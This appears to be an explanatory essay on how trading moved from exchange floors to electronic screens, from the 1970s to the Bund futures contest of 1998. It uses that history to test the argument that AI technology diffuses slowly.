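# Algorithmic and high-frequency trading as a case of fast competitive automation

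## How trades are made and why trading is a test of slow diffusion

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders. High-frequency trading is a form of algorithmic trading in which firms hold positions very briefly and profit partly by reacting faster than rivals. In the mid-1990s, people still used voice, hand signals or the telephone to set most prices for American stocks and futures (contracts to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now). By the mid-2010s, programs did most of this work, and the exchanges had closed most of the pits where futures traders stood.

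The automation of trading bears on a dispute about how quickly artificial intelligence will spread. Some researchers expect AI to take decades to change how most people work, as electricity and the computer did. Trading seems to have changed faster, but whether it did, and why, depends on which part of a trade one looks at.

### An order on a floor

Around 1970, a customer buying 1,000 shares on the New York Stock Exchange would telephone a broker, whose office passed the order to a clerk in a booth at the edge of the trading floor. The clerk handed a slip of paper to a floor broker, who walked it to the one post on the floor where that stock was traded. The specialist, the dealer to whom the exchange had assigned the stock, stood at the post.

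The floor broker asks for the market, and the specialist quotes two prices, say $40 bid and $40¼ offered. The specialist will buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one. The broker can pay $40¼ at once, or look for another broker in the crowd who will sell at $40⅛. The broker can also leave a limit order, an instruction to wait and buy only at a stated price or better. The specialist writes it by hand in a book of unfilled orders that few others on the floor are allowed to see.

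The gap between the two prices is the bid-ask spread. A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and makes a living from the spread. A specialist who buys 1,000 shares at $40 and sells them at $40¼ earns $250. According to Peter Van Doren's *Securities Regulation*, specialists owned seats on the exchange, and spreads around 1980 more than covered their costs.

Part of the spread compensates the market maker for the risk of trading with customers who know more. Suppose a share p of incoming orders comes from people who know the price is about to move by an amount d, and the market maker quotes a distance s either side of the middle price. The market maker earns s on each ordinary order, loses d − s on each informed one, and breaks even when s = p × d. If one order in ten is informed and the coming move is a dollar, s is ten cents and the spread is twenty cents. A market maker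 who can change a quote before the informed order arrives avoids the loss and can quote a narrower spread. This is why latency, the delay between an event in the market and a trader's order reaching the exchange, became so important once machines did the quoting.

Futures exchanges used open outcry instead of specialists. Traders stood together in a pit and made bids and offers by shouting and hand signals, and anyone in the pit could accept. Traders known as locals, who dealt for their own accounts, did most of the market making.

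### An order on a screen

On an electronic exchange the specialist's private book becomes the limit order book, a list of unfilled offers to buy and sell that software ranks by price and then by time of arrival. Most traders can see at least part of it. A small one might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares | Time of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $40.03 | 500 | 10:00:02 |
| Sell | $40.02 | 400 | 10:00:04 |
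| Sell | $40.02 | 300 | 10:00:01 |
| Buy | $40.01 | 600 | 10:00:03 |
| Buy | $40.00 | 900 | 09:59:58 |

An order now arrives to buy 1,000 shares at whatever price is available. The exchange's matching software fills it with the 300 shares offered first at $40.02, then the 400 offered next at that price, then 300 of the 500 offered at $40.03. The buyer pays an average of $40.023 a share, and the spread widens from one cent to two. Had the buyer set a limit of $40.02, the order would have bought 700 shares, and the other 300 would have stayed in the book as the new highest bid.

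No clerk, floor broker or specialist handles this trade. Nobody holds an assigned post either, so any firm with a connection can act as a market maker by quoting prices to both buy and sell. Among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first, which gives firms a stronger reason to be fast than they had on the trading floor.

### Four jobs, automated at different times

People on a trading floor did several jobs at once, and programs took over those jobs at different times. Matching buyers with sellers moved to machines first. It is also the simplest job to write down, since the ranking rule above covers nearly all of it.

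Executing a large order is harder. A mutual fund that offered half a million shares at once would drive the price down, just as the 1,000-share order above drove it up. Funds used to pay brokers to feed such orders into the market with discretion, but now they mostly use execution algorithms. *The Need For Speed*, a guide from the Washington think tank Third Way, gives the example of an algorithm that sells Coca-Cola shares equal to 5% of each hour's trading volume, or at most 50,000 shares in an hour when a million change hands. At that pace, selling half a million shares takes ten hours, or about a day and a half of New York trading. Selling slowly moves the price less, but the price may fall while the fund waits.

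Specialists, locals and bank dealers used to make their living by quoting prices as market makers. A program that does this job must revise its quotes whenever related prices move and keep the firm from accumulating too much of any one security. Most of the automation of market making and execution came in the 2000s. The remaining job, choosing what to own, belongs to investors and fund managers, and people still do much of it. The larger part of trading volume comes from programs that quote prices or carry out a purchase someone else has chosen, so the phrase "machines trade most stocks" mainly describes these programs rather than ones that pick companies.

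Most trading algorithms of the 2000s were also rules that people wrote by hand, as far as outsiders can tell, since firms guard their code. The Coca-Cola instruction, for example, fits in a sentence. Firms fitted the numbers in such rules to past prices, and some used much more complex statistics, but they rarely used machine learning, in which a program derives its own rule from data.

### The argument that diffusion takes decades

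The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They separate four stages. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use grows, which may require firms, laws and habits to change.

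In trading, a method for matching orders by computer would be an invention, and a system that an exchange could install would be an innovation. Adoption would be one exchange or bank switching to that system. Diffusion would be the wider change, including new rules, different staff, and the end of trading floors.

Each stage can only go so fast, and the last is the slowest. The argument's main precedent is electrification, as studied by the economic historian Paul David. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power still hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam with electricity until they rebuilt their plants around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

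Safety also slows diffusion, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it does so most in tasks where errors do serious harm. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a supplier of hospital software. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Self-driving cars show more generally how safety slows progress. Driving produces data that improves the software, and better software can drive in more places, but the danger of each round limits how much larger the next can be. This loop has taken over two decades. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours because its mistakes did no harm.

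From this they conclude that, up to April 2025, "we have not seen examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks", even where no regulation stood in the way. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, said that the remaining barriers would still take a couple of decades to overcome. He reported that the accuracy of leading AI agents had risen sharply over roughly two years of releases, while their reliability, measured partly by whether an agent succeeds at the same task every time, had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

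Others see evidence of faster adoption. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, reported that 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, double the share two years before, and that AI had reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. Narayanan and Kapoor count hours instead. They note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. A later survey of 6,000 executives, summarised by the newsletter arpitrage in notes for a New York University course on AI in finance, found the same gap: 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an hour and a half a week. Hours seem the better measure here, because trading changed as programs did more of the work, and the number of firms that owned a program would have shown little of that change.

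An average also hides large differences between fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives one to four years for coding assistants to spread widely among software developers. For medical AI that already matches human diagnosis in research settings, it adds three to five years for approval, clinical integration and training. So it is useful to ask which fields adopt AI quickly and what they have in common.

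### Trading as a possible exception

Narayanan and Kapoor write that arms races might occur if the competitive benefits of AI were great enough to break the usual pattern. Firms would then deploy AI with too little oversight because a more careful firm would lose to its rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such races to stay within particular sectors and want those sectors' regulators to deal with them. Their precedents include steamboats and meatpacking, where firms could pass the cost of accidents on to other people. They leave military AI out of the analysis.

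The essay mentions trading once, as an example of regulators acting after an accident, the Flash Crash of 2010. It does not discuss how quickly programs had taken over the market beforehand. Trading has not had an essay of its own since. The list that Narayanan and Kapoor keep in *At a glance* includes applications of the framework to software, law and science, but none to trading.

Trading fits their description of an exception fairly well. When a price goes out of date, the first firm to reach it takes the profit and the second gets nothing. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* describes a cable that Spread Networks laid for such firms, which microwave links soon made obsolete. A trading firm also knows its profit at the end of each day, so its feedback time, the time it takes to tell from results whether a strategy works, can be very short. In the 2026 keynote Narayanan observed that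 AI is much better at tasks whose results someone can check. If trading automated quickly because its payoff is easy to measure, other fields with a clear measure of success should do the same, even though electricity spread slowly. But trading may instead have automated quickly because securities are standard goods that exist as records, and because regulators rewrote the rules in ways that favoured machines. Other fields may have a clear measure of success but neither of those advantages.

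One objection to using trading as a test is that hand-written rules are not AI. This objection is weaker than it seems, because *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) extends its view to similar technologies that nobody calls AI. But it does limit what trading can prove. In an earlier review of about fifty uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, including in criminal risk and insurance, Narayanan and Kapoor found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical models. Trading in the 2000s also used simple methods where money was at stake. It is good evidence of how fast firms will hand work to programs they can read. The later and slower arrival of machine learning in the same firms is better evidence for programs they cannot read.

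The other objection is that trading may not be a consequential task in the relevant sense. A bad trade usually loses money for the firm that made it, and unlike a medical error, it doesn't leave a patient untreated. But *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the Financial System* (Lo, 2017) lists flash crashes, fire sales and catastrophic trading errors among the side effects of financial technology, and these affect people who never chose to trade with a machine. Perhaps most trading errors are small enough to let firms experiment quickly, while a few are large enough that regulators have to worry about them.

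Automated market making poses a harder problem for Narayanan's side because it does not fit his own account of software work. He divides a programmer's job into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it to a customer, and finds that AI shortens only the middle part. Execution algorithms fit this account, since a person still chooses what the fund buys. But automated market making replaced a whole occupation, including its judgement. The program decides the price, makes the trade and manages the resulting position, while people set limits and watch.

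The diffusion lag in trading, the time between when the technology became usable and when it was widely used, depends on the starting date. Counting from the late 1990s to the early 2010s gives about fifteen years, which is quick compared with electrification. Counting from 1971, when Nasdaq began to show dealers' quotes on screens, to 2015, when Chicago's main futures exchange closed most of its pits, gives forty-four years, slightly longer than the lag David found for electric power.

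Neither 1971 nor 1997 is obviously the right starting date. In 1971 screens displayed prices, but dealers still agreed trades by telephone, so it is a stretch to call automated trading usable then. Starting in 1997, when new American rules made dealers show their customers' better prices to the whole market, leaves out the years when exchange members and existing rules kept automated trading marginal. Such obstacles are what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by slow diffusion, so a fifteen-year figure counted from 1997 may measure only the faster spread that followed.

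## 1971 to 1996: electronic markets appear while the large floors resist

Electronic trading is slightly older than Nasdaq. In 1969 Instinet opened a network on which large investors could trade shares with one another by computer, and the Pacific Stock Exchange in California began to execute small customer orders automatically. Twenty years later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reported in *Automation in U.S. and Foreign Securities Markets* (1989) that people still executed about 93% of the share volume in stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Instinet had less than 3% of the volume in the main American stocks.

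### Machines around the specialist

In March 1976 the NYSE began to use DOT (Designated Order Turnaround), a computer system that sent orders from a broker's office straight to the specialist's post. At first DOT took orders of only 100 shares, and by 1989 it took some as large as 30,099. Orders sent through DOT bypassed the clerk in the booth and the floor broker, but the specialist still set the price and made the trade.

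In 1978 the NYSE joined a network that linked it to its smaller rivals in other cities. Each order came out of a teletype machine on paper, and a specialist filled it. *Transformation & Regulation*, the SEC Historical Society's history of American stock markets, quotes Bill Lupien, who had proposed the link for the Pacific exchange, as saying that automatic execution had certainly been possible but the NYSE did not want it. The smaller exchanges did let computers fill orders, but in Boston, Chicago and California a small order first waited on the specialist's screen for 15 seconds so that the specialist could offer a better price.

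Automation went further in bonds and thinly traded stocks. Trading a corporate bond at the NYSE had involved nine steps and sometimes an hour's search through filing cabinets. The exchange's Automated Bond System, which went live in 1977, listed bids and offers and proposed matches, which became binding only after the brokers approved a printed copy in the bond room. In the same year the Toronto Stock Exchange introduced CATS (Computer Assisted Trading System), a true limit order book in which brokers could match orders on screen. Toronto used it only for stocks that seldom traded, and in 1989 about 80% of the exchange's volume was still in stocks outside the system. The exchange became fully electronic twenty years after it introduced CATS.

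### Who owned the exchanges

Michael Gorham, a finance professor and former Chicago exchange official, explains this pattern in *The long, promising evolution of screen-based trading* (2011). The members who traded on an exchange also owned it and voted on its rules. They adopted the ticker tape within a few years of its invention in 1867, and later replaced chalkboards with electronic displays, because these gave customers prices and drew their business to the floor. They resisted machines that matched buyers with sellers because these would have taken their work.

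Suppose an exchange has 1,000 members, and screen trading would save customers $50 million a year, nearly all of it from the commissions and spreads that members collect. Each member would lose about $50,000 a year, and the customers who would gain have no vote on the change. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, members also owned exchanges to protect a valuable and very specialised skill, which screen trading makes largely useless.

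William Batten, the NYSE's chairman, had pushed for more technology, yet in 1980 he still described the exchange's systems as designed to respect "the crucial importance of human judgment in making execution decisions". Between 1982 and 1995 the NYSE spent more than $1 billion on screens, mobile phones and hand-held terminals, so neither a lack of money nor a fear of computers held it back.

Members of the Cincinnati Stock Exchange had little to protect by the 1970s, because the exchange was losing business and its seats were losing value. The Weeden brothers, who ran a brokerage and resented the cost of dealing with New York's specialists, offered it a matching system. In 1980 it closed its floor and became the first fully electronic stock exchange. According to Gorham, opposition in New York grew intense as Cincinnati's share of trading approached 5%. By 1988 Cincinnati handled about 0.5%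 of the share volume in NYSE-listed stocks. No other American exchange was among the first twenty in the world to convert to electronic trading.

Member ownership explains why the floors would not convert to electronic trading, but not why nobody opened a rival exchange. In futures, part of the reason was American law, which banned trading outside authorised exchanges and required any new exchange to get approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal futures regulator.

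### INTEX

Eugene Grummer, a retired futures broker from Merrill Lynch, thought the floors in Chicago and New York cheated their customers. A customer outside the pit knew the last price and perhaps a recent bid and offer. Orders often traded at a worse price, and without an accurate record of the sequence of trades, a broker could easily trade ahead of a customer. Grummer wanted to replace the pit with a screen. He raised money from Wallace Sparkman, a Texas oilman, and recruited Junius Peake, a former partner in a securities firm, as chief executive.

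The designers of the INTEX exchange meant to open it in the United States. After informal meetings with CFTC staff, they concluded that the big exchanges would object and that approval would take far too long. They chose Bermuda, partly because the London clearing house that would guarantee their trades already had an office there. This put the exchange almost 800 miles from most of its customers, at the far end of an undersea cable. The designers also tried to include every feature that a prospective user suggested, and they announced and then cancelled several opening dates.

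INTEX opened on 25 October 1984, having sold fewer than half of its memberships and terminals. Its only product was a gold future. New futures usually do best when prices are rising and people are keen to buy, but gold had been falling for almost five years. On the first day 142 contracts traded, and business never improved.

Gorham mostly blames the Chicago exchanges. A brokerage that wanted to trade on INTEX was usually also a member in Chicago, where it rented booths beside the pits. The exchanges suggested that a firm sending orders to Bermuda might lose its best booths. No broker would risk that for a market that traded 142 contracts a day, and without brokers the market could not grow.

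Much of this account comes from Patrick Catania, who worked at INTEX, so it largely reflects the losing side's view. The exchange might have failed even without any threats, because of the late software, the cable and the choice of gold. According to *N.Z. futures pioneering*, a report in the Christchurch *Press*, the manager of a planned screen exchange in New Zealand told a seminar in May 1984, before INTEX opened, that overseas attempts had failed because their systems were too complicated. The threat over booths is still the most telling detail, since it would have worked even against a perfect system.

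### New exchanges with no floor to protect

The New Zealand exchange opened in January 1985, nearly five months late. Seven wool traders in four cities had wanted a futures market, each in his own city. They agreed on screen trading because nobody would have to travel, and brought in ten financial institutions as partners. In the early years, 200 contracts was a busy day, only slightly more than INTEX traded on its first day. But New Zealand's backers were willing to wait and add products, and no local trading floor could threaten their brokers.

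In Sweden, Olof Stenhammar, who had learned about options (contracts that give a right, but no duty, to buy or sell at a set price) as a broker in New Jersey, opened OM in 1985 with the support of a large bank and the Wallenberg industrial group. OM made a profit in its first year and traded 30,000 contracts a day within two years. A competitor opened with a trading floor, which OM did not have, and soon disappeared.

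Switzerland's exchange, SOFFEX, followed in 1988. Levecq and Weber (1995), in *Electronic Markets and Floor Markets*, call it the first fully electronic futures market, although Gorham says INTEX was first. Germany had no futures exchange because its law treated futures as gambling. A group of banks in five cities got the law changed, bought SOFFEX's software to save time, and in 1990 opened the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), which later took trading in the most important German contract from London's floor.

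Gorham counts eight successes among the first ten screen-based futures and options exchanges, most of them new institutions in countries without an established rival. In New Zealand and Germany, banks helped to found the exchange. As customers of the futures market, banks paid the spreads that a screen would narrow, so they stood to gain from screens, while Chicago's members voted against them because they stood to lose.

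### Globex, for use after dark

Chicago's exchanges began moving toward electronic trading because they worried about losing business to Japan. Japanese firms traded heavily in Chicago but had to stay up all night to do so, and an exchange in Tokyo could list the same interest-rate and currency contracts. The Chicago Board of Trade, the older of the city's two big exchanges, responded in 1987 with evening sessions in the pits. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange proposed Globex, a screen system built with the news agency Reuters for hours when the floor was closed.

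Leo Melamed, who led the project, had to persuade the people in the pits to accept it. He and the exchange's chairman promised that Globex would never open during the normal trading day unless the members voted for it, and that members would get 70% of its profits. The members approved it overwhelmingly within weeks. It opened in June 1992, almost five years later. By then the Board of Trade was a partner, but The Independent reported that rivalry between the two exchanges was holding back the $100 million system. In 1994 the Board of Trade left to develop its own.

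INTEX had already tried to offer trading after the floors closed. WatersTechnology's *INTEX Seeks Service Bureau Role, Offers To Lease Network To Others* reports that a new chief executive stopped competing with the pits and offered to handle trades for other exchanges while their floors were closed. The floors accepted electronic trading during hours when it took no business from their members.

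### Whether screens were better

Levecq and Weber describe another argument members made for the floor, that it made trading easier for customers. Suppose the best bid in a pit is 49 and the best offer is 50. A local sells to a customer at 50 and wants to buy back at 49 before the price moves. In the pit he can shout louder and push forward. On a screen he joins the queue behind everyone who bid 49 earlier, and Levecq and Weber expect him to wait twice as long. Because each trade would be riskier, fewer locals would make markets, and customers would find it harder to trade immediately. A bid on a screen also stays open until its owner types a cancellation, so somebody may trade against it first, whereas a shouted bid lapses unless the trader repeats it.

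In a busy pit, traders could hear only their neighbours, and prices could differ from one side to the other. Buyer and seller sometimes wrote down different trades. But in 1990 the pit was still hard to match for speed. *The Operation of Futures Markets*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Bulls and Bears* (1990), put the time from a telephone order to a completed trade at about three seconds. The Office, which advised Congress on technology, blamed some of the markets' problems on reluctance to adopt machines that threatened traditional roles. It also thought there was too little experience of electronic markets for the government to require particular technologies.

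Levecq and Weber compared growth in trading volume from 1990 to 1994 across 150 large futures and options contracts. Volume grew faster every year in the contracts traded on screens. However, there were only 9 of these at the start and 31 at the end, mostly on young exchanges, which tend to grow quickly. The growth shows that customers were willing to trade on screens, but not that the same contracts would have cost more to trade in a pit.

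Several later studies measured trading costs or their effects directly, and they disagree. *Liquidity, Transaction Costs, and Reintermediation in Electronic Markets* (Domowitz, 2001) reports that between 1996 and 1998 a trade in a worldwide basket of shares cost an average of 0.71% of its value. A fund that replaced its whole portfolio twice a year paid this four times a year, which used up 23% of its average return. On a group of automated European exchanges, commissions and fees were 41% below the world average, and other costs, such as the spread, were 66% below it. A shorter version of the paper also compares countries statistically, allowing for market size, turnover and volatility, and estimates that automation saved 0.33% to 0.46% of a trade's value.

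Domowitz also had the records of one large American investor, which between 1992 and 1996 sent some trades in Nasdaq stocks to four electronic systems and others to 34 traditional dealers. The electronic trades cost about 32% less. This comparison avoids differences between countries, but the investor chose where to send each trade and tended to send the easy ones to the electronic systems. Domowitz therefore split the trades by difficulty. The saving was 28% on small trades and 10% on large ones, and it almost vanished for the shares of big companies. The dealers also traded by telephone, so the comparison is of little use for judging electronic systems against a specialist or a pit.

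Jain (2005), in *Financial Market Design and the Equity Premium*, used the dates when the leading exchanges of 120 countries announced and introduced electronic trading to look for a change in the equity premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets. One way to estimate it is from dividends. If a share pays $4 next year, the dividend is expected to grow by 3% a year, and the price is $50, buyers are accepting a return of 4/50 + 3%, or 11%. If the price rises to about $57 and nothing else changes, they are accepting 10%, and companies can raise money more cheaply.

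Jain found that the premium fell significantly after the switch, most of all in emerging markets, and that share prices rose around the time of the change. Comparing each country with its own past controls for lasting differences between countries, which Domowitz's averages don't. It can't fully rule out that the results come from other market-opening reforms that governments made while modernising their exchanges, though the quick rise in prices makes this less likely to be the full explanation. The result is least informative about places with large, busy floors, which were the ones that resisted.

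In *Automated Versus Floor Trading*, Venkataraman (2001) paired similar companies whose shares traded on the automated Paris Bourse and on the NYSE, and compared the cost of trading them. Trading in Paris cost more by 0.14% of the value of a trade, or $56 on 1,000 shares at $40, even after he adjusted for price increments and the risk of dealing with better-informed traders. He concluded that automated systems, in their form at the time, might not fully reproduce what people on a floor could do.

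Matching companies removes many of the differences that Domowitz and Jain had to adjust for, but it leaves only two exchanges, which differed in their laws, investors and competitors as well as their trading systems. Madhavan (2001) questioned some of Venkataraman's interpretations in *Discussion*, a reply in the same issue of the *Journal of Finance*. A later study with the same kind of matching, *Centralised order books versus hybrid order books*, found that trading was cheaper in Paris than in London, where dealers worked alongside an electronic book. Paris also had brokers who negotiated large trades in private. *Does an Electronic Stock Exchange Need an Upstairs Market?* (Venkataraman and Bessembinder, 2003) found that these trades cost between a fifth and about a third of what they would have cost on the electronic book.

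These results fit together if screens were much better than telephone dealers and small or quiet floors, but not yet better than the best floor in the world, New York's. In that case not all of New York's delay was obstruction, since its customers may have had little to gain from a screen in the mid-1990s. Toronto's delay is harder to excuse, because the exchange had a working system in 1977 and for years limited it to the stocks its members cared about least.

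## 1990 to 2021: futures trading leaves the floors

The future on the Bund, the German government's ten-year bond, was the first major futures contract to move from a trading floor to a rival exchange's screens. Banks use it to protect against falling bond prices. A bank that owned DM 25 million of Bunds could sell 100 contracts, each covering DM 250,000 of bonds, and if prices fell, it would gain on the futures roughly what it lost on the bonds. The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) opened a Bund pit in 1988, and the contract soon became its busiest. The DTB, the German banks' electronic exchange, launched an almost identical contract on 23 November 1990.

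### Why London should have kept the Bund

Gorham, in *Focus*, writes that it had been virtually impossible to take a busy futures contract away from the exchange that already had it. The reason is liquidity, the ease with which a trader can buy or sell a large amount without moving the price. Pirrong (2005), in *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market*, estimated liquidity on both exchanges with an equation for the proportional change in price at each trade:

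change in price = λ × V + the effect of news

V is the number of contracts in the order, and λ (lambda) is how far each contract pushes the price. On days when an exchange traded between 100,000 and 200,000 Bund contracts, Pirrong estimated λ at about 0.0000004 in London and 0.0000014 in Frankfurt. An order for 100 contracts would move the price by 0.004% in London and 0.014% in Frankfurt, or about DM 10 and DM 35 a contract. He suspects that Frankfurt's figure was higher because screens hide a trader's identity, which makes it easier for people with private information to trade unnoticed.

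λ also depends on how many other people are trading. In a busy market, informed traders place a smaller share of the orders, so dealers don't have to move their prices as much when a large order arrives. Each trader therefore does best by going where the others already are, and in doing so improves that market for the next one. Pirrong found that λ barely changed between 200,000 and 120,000 contracts a day but rose steeply between 120,000 and 40,000. A new exchange starts on the steep part.

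Economists call a market like this "tippy". Nearly all the trading gathers in one place, and if enough of it leaves, the same process works in reverse. A trader with an order of V contracts will choose the new exchange only when

new exchange's price impact + fees and brokerage < old exchange's price impact + fees and brokerage

with each cost measured per contract. Lower fees can make up for worse liquidity, but only if the gap in liquidity is already small.

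### Stuck at 30%

The DTB's first days were very disappointing. *How and When Do Markets Tip?* (Cantillon and Yin, 2007) describes how its founders kept the Bund contract going. In mid-1991 the leading German banks signed a gentlemen's agreement to act as market makers for the Bund in Frankfurt, and by mid-July the DTB had almost 20% of the trading. In November the banks committed to specific volumes. The DTB's share then reached about 30% and stayed there from 1992 to 1996.

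*Electronic versus open outcry markets* (Breedon and Holland, 1998), a Bank of England study, found that by the middle of the decade trading cost about the same on Frankfurt's screens as in London's pit. Trades on London's floor were larger, and business tended to move there when prices were volatile. For several years, most customers still chose London, even though they could trade an ordinary order about as cheaply in Frankfurt.

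While this share stayed stable, Bund futures trading grew fifteen-fold over the 1990s, so 30% of it became a large market in its own right, well down Pirrong's curve. More firms were also gaining the right to connect to the DTB. Screens could be installed anywhere, but national regulators had to recognise a foreign exchange before local firms could trade on it, and at first only firms with an office in Germany could use the DTB.

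In September 1994 members of the French futures exchange, MATIF, and Dutch firms trading their own money gained access to the DTB. In January 1996 the European Union's Investment Services Directive came into force, letting an exchange or firm authorised in one member state operate in all of them. The next month the CFTC issued a letter allowing traders in the United States to use the DTB. Pirrong dates American access to March 1997, when the DTB got permission to install terminals in the United States. The later date probably matters more, since American business was only 0.1% of the DTB's volume in January 1997. These changes did not help LIFFE, whose members had to keep staff on a floor in London.

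### The market tips

In August 1997 the DTB extended its trading hours to match LIFFE's. On 1 September it stopped charging transaction fees on the Bund, and LIFFE did the same on 18 September. Both waivers ran out at the end of the year. From 1 January 1998 the DTB abolished its DM 102,000 entry fee and DM 34,000 annual fee, and it capped a user's total trading fees at DM 4,500, so traders who reached the cap paid nothing for further contracts. LIFFE went back to charging 42 pence a contract and did not cut this to 25 pence until 27 March.

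By then the DTB was offering LIFFE's members a computer and its trading software. It also ran a full-page advertisement in the *Financial Times* that began "Sorry Liffe", according to Euromoney. At 10am on 5 June the traders in London's Bund pit stopped for a moment's silence as the June contract expired. Callaway (1998), in *Futures traders silenced by German rival*, reported that LIFFE traded about 31,000 of the next contract that day, mostly from traders moving out of the old one, while Frankfurt traded more than 270,800.

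| Month | LIFFE's share of Bund futures |
|---|---|
| January 1997 | about 65% |
| Summer 1997 | 70% to 75% |
| December 1997 | 50% to 60% |
| March 1998 | about 30% |
| April 1998 | 19% |
| May 1998 | 17% |
| June 1998 | about 10% |
| July 1998 | under 5% |
| October 1998 | under 0.1% |

These figures come from several sources and are not fully consistent. Those for January 1997, July 1998 and October 1998 are from Pirrong. Those for March and April 1998 are from Verity (1998), in *Liffe still losing ground to rival*, who also gives 70% for the summer of 1997. The 75% and 10% are from Callaway (1998), in *Battle of the bourses*, and the share for May is calculated from the volumes in his earlier report, 1.2 million contracts in London and 5.7 million in Frankfurt. For December 1997, Pirrong gives the DTB 40%, while Cantillon and Yin put the two exchanges almost level at the end of the year.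 All the sources show that London lost its lead around the turn of the year and almost all of its remaining share within about six months.

LIFFE's total volume fell by only 6% in 1998, according to the CFTC's *Top 10 World Futures and Option Exchanges*, because it still dominated futures on short-term interest rates. In May 1998 a LIFFE spokesperson told Verity that no electronic system could reproduce the way the pits traded those products. But the exchange was already asking its members to vote for a screen system and for changes to its ownership. In February 1999 it stopped being a members' association, and it moved the rest of its business to screens. It gave up the floor while the floor still handled most of its volume, presumably because it had just seen how quickly an exchange could lose its lead.

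### Fees, access or pressure on the banks

Pirrong thinks fees and running costs decided the timing. Bid-ask spreads in London hardly widened until LIFFE's share had fallen below a fifth, so worsening prices in the pit don't explain why customers left. In October 1997 an order for 100 contracts still cost about $4 a contract less in London, counting price impact and exchange fees. In November the DTB's price impact fell to about London's level, and only orders of more than 165 contracts remained cheaper in the pit. The January fee cap made the DTB about 50 cents a contract cheaper on 100-contract orders for traders who had reached the cap, a tiny saving on a contract covering DM 250,000 of bonds. That month the DTB's share rose by 17 percentage points, the biggest jump of the contest.

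The figures on price impact are less reliable than those on spreads. LIFFE did not reliably record trade sizes, so Pirrong had to infer them from price movements and daily totals, and he warns that this method probably overstates the cost differences on large orders. The figures also leave out brokerage costs. Price Waterhouse estimated that executing a trade cost about three times as much on a floor as on a screen, which would add to the DTB's advantage.

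None of this explains how the DTB came close enough for 50 cents to matter. To see who joined, Cantillon and Yin recorded the month-by-month membership of all 578 financial groups that belonged to either exchange in the 1990s. Of the 361 groups that belonged to neither exchange at the start, 285 joined the DTB. At most 75 LIFFE members joined it, and no more than 11 of those later left London. Cantillon and Yin say the count of newcomers is about 50 too high, because the DTB itself was new in January 1990. Even after that correction, newcomers who joined the DTB outnumbered LIFFE members who did by about three to one.

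They then modelled each group's monthly choice to join LIFFE, the DTB, both or neither. The value of joining depends on fees, liquidity and a start-up cost, such as opening an office and training staff, which varies with the firm's location and the rules in force. They estimated this hidden cost at roughly three times the DTB's entry fee. The hidden cost fell after the 1996 directive, and their estimates imply that the odds that a firm based elsewhere in the EU would join the DTB in a given month rose about eightfold, with a wide margin of error. They concluded that cheaper cross-border access was the main cause of the DTB's victory and liquidity a secondary one.

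Cantillon and Yin call these results preliminary, with good reason. In the model, higher transaction fees appear to attract members, which makes little sense unless fees are a proxy for something else, and the estimates for liquidity change with the way the model is set up. The data cover who joined but not how much they traded. Timing is also a problem. Eurex's *Monthly Statistics Derivatives Market* (2000) shows participants in Britain rising from 25 to 66 during 1998, when the DTB had already drawn level and dropped its entry fee, so some newcomers probably joined because it was winning. The abstract of a revised version, *Competition between Exchanges* (Cantillon and Yin, 2008), includes liquidity alongside access as part of the main explanation.

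Some people in London blamed politics, and a comment in The Independent attributed much of the DTB's success to "arm-twisting by the German authorities", who wanted German banks to move their business to Frankfurt. Cantillon and Yin tested for a national bias and found none in membership decisions. If anything, German investment banks valued LIFFE more highly relative to the DTB than American ones did. But whatever role the authorities played, the banks' promises of 1991 were a kind of sponsorship, and Pirrong doubts that the DTB would have reached a useful size without them. German members still accounted for about 81% of its volume in 1997, but about 40% by mid-1999.

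So the German banks probably kept the DTB alive until foreign firms could join, the newcomers brought its liquidity close to London's, and the fee cap completed the switch. The technology had been ready since 1990, but for most of the contest the DTB lacked permission to put its screens where the customers were. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that rules and institutions slow adoption. Once those obstacles had gone, however, the switch took about a year, much less time than their view would suggest.

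### Chicago and New York hold on

MATIF in Paris moved next, introducing screens beside its pits in April 1998 and becoming fully electronic by June. The two big Chicago exchanges, which together had about a third of the world's futures and options volume in 1998, still did most of their business in pits during the day. Open outcry accounted for most of the volume at the Chicago Board of Trade until 2003.

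The Chicago Board of Trade avoided a loss like London's, partly by learning from it. Eurex, formed in 1998 when the DTB merged with Switzerland's SOFFEX, tried to take American government bond futures from the Board of Trade. Pirrong reports that the Board of Trade cut its fees just before Eurex began trading them, and that Eurex had no group of loyal American banks to send it orders. Eurex won only a trivial share in the first months. The Board of Trade also had its own electronic system by then, so customers who preferred screens didn't have to leave the exchange. Pirrong concludes that a new exchange can take a contract only if it controls a lot of orders and the old one is slow to match its prices, and that such cases will be rare.

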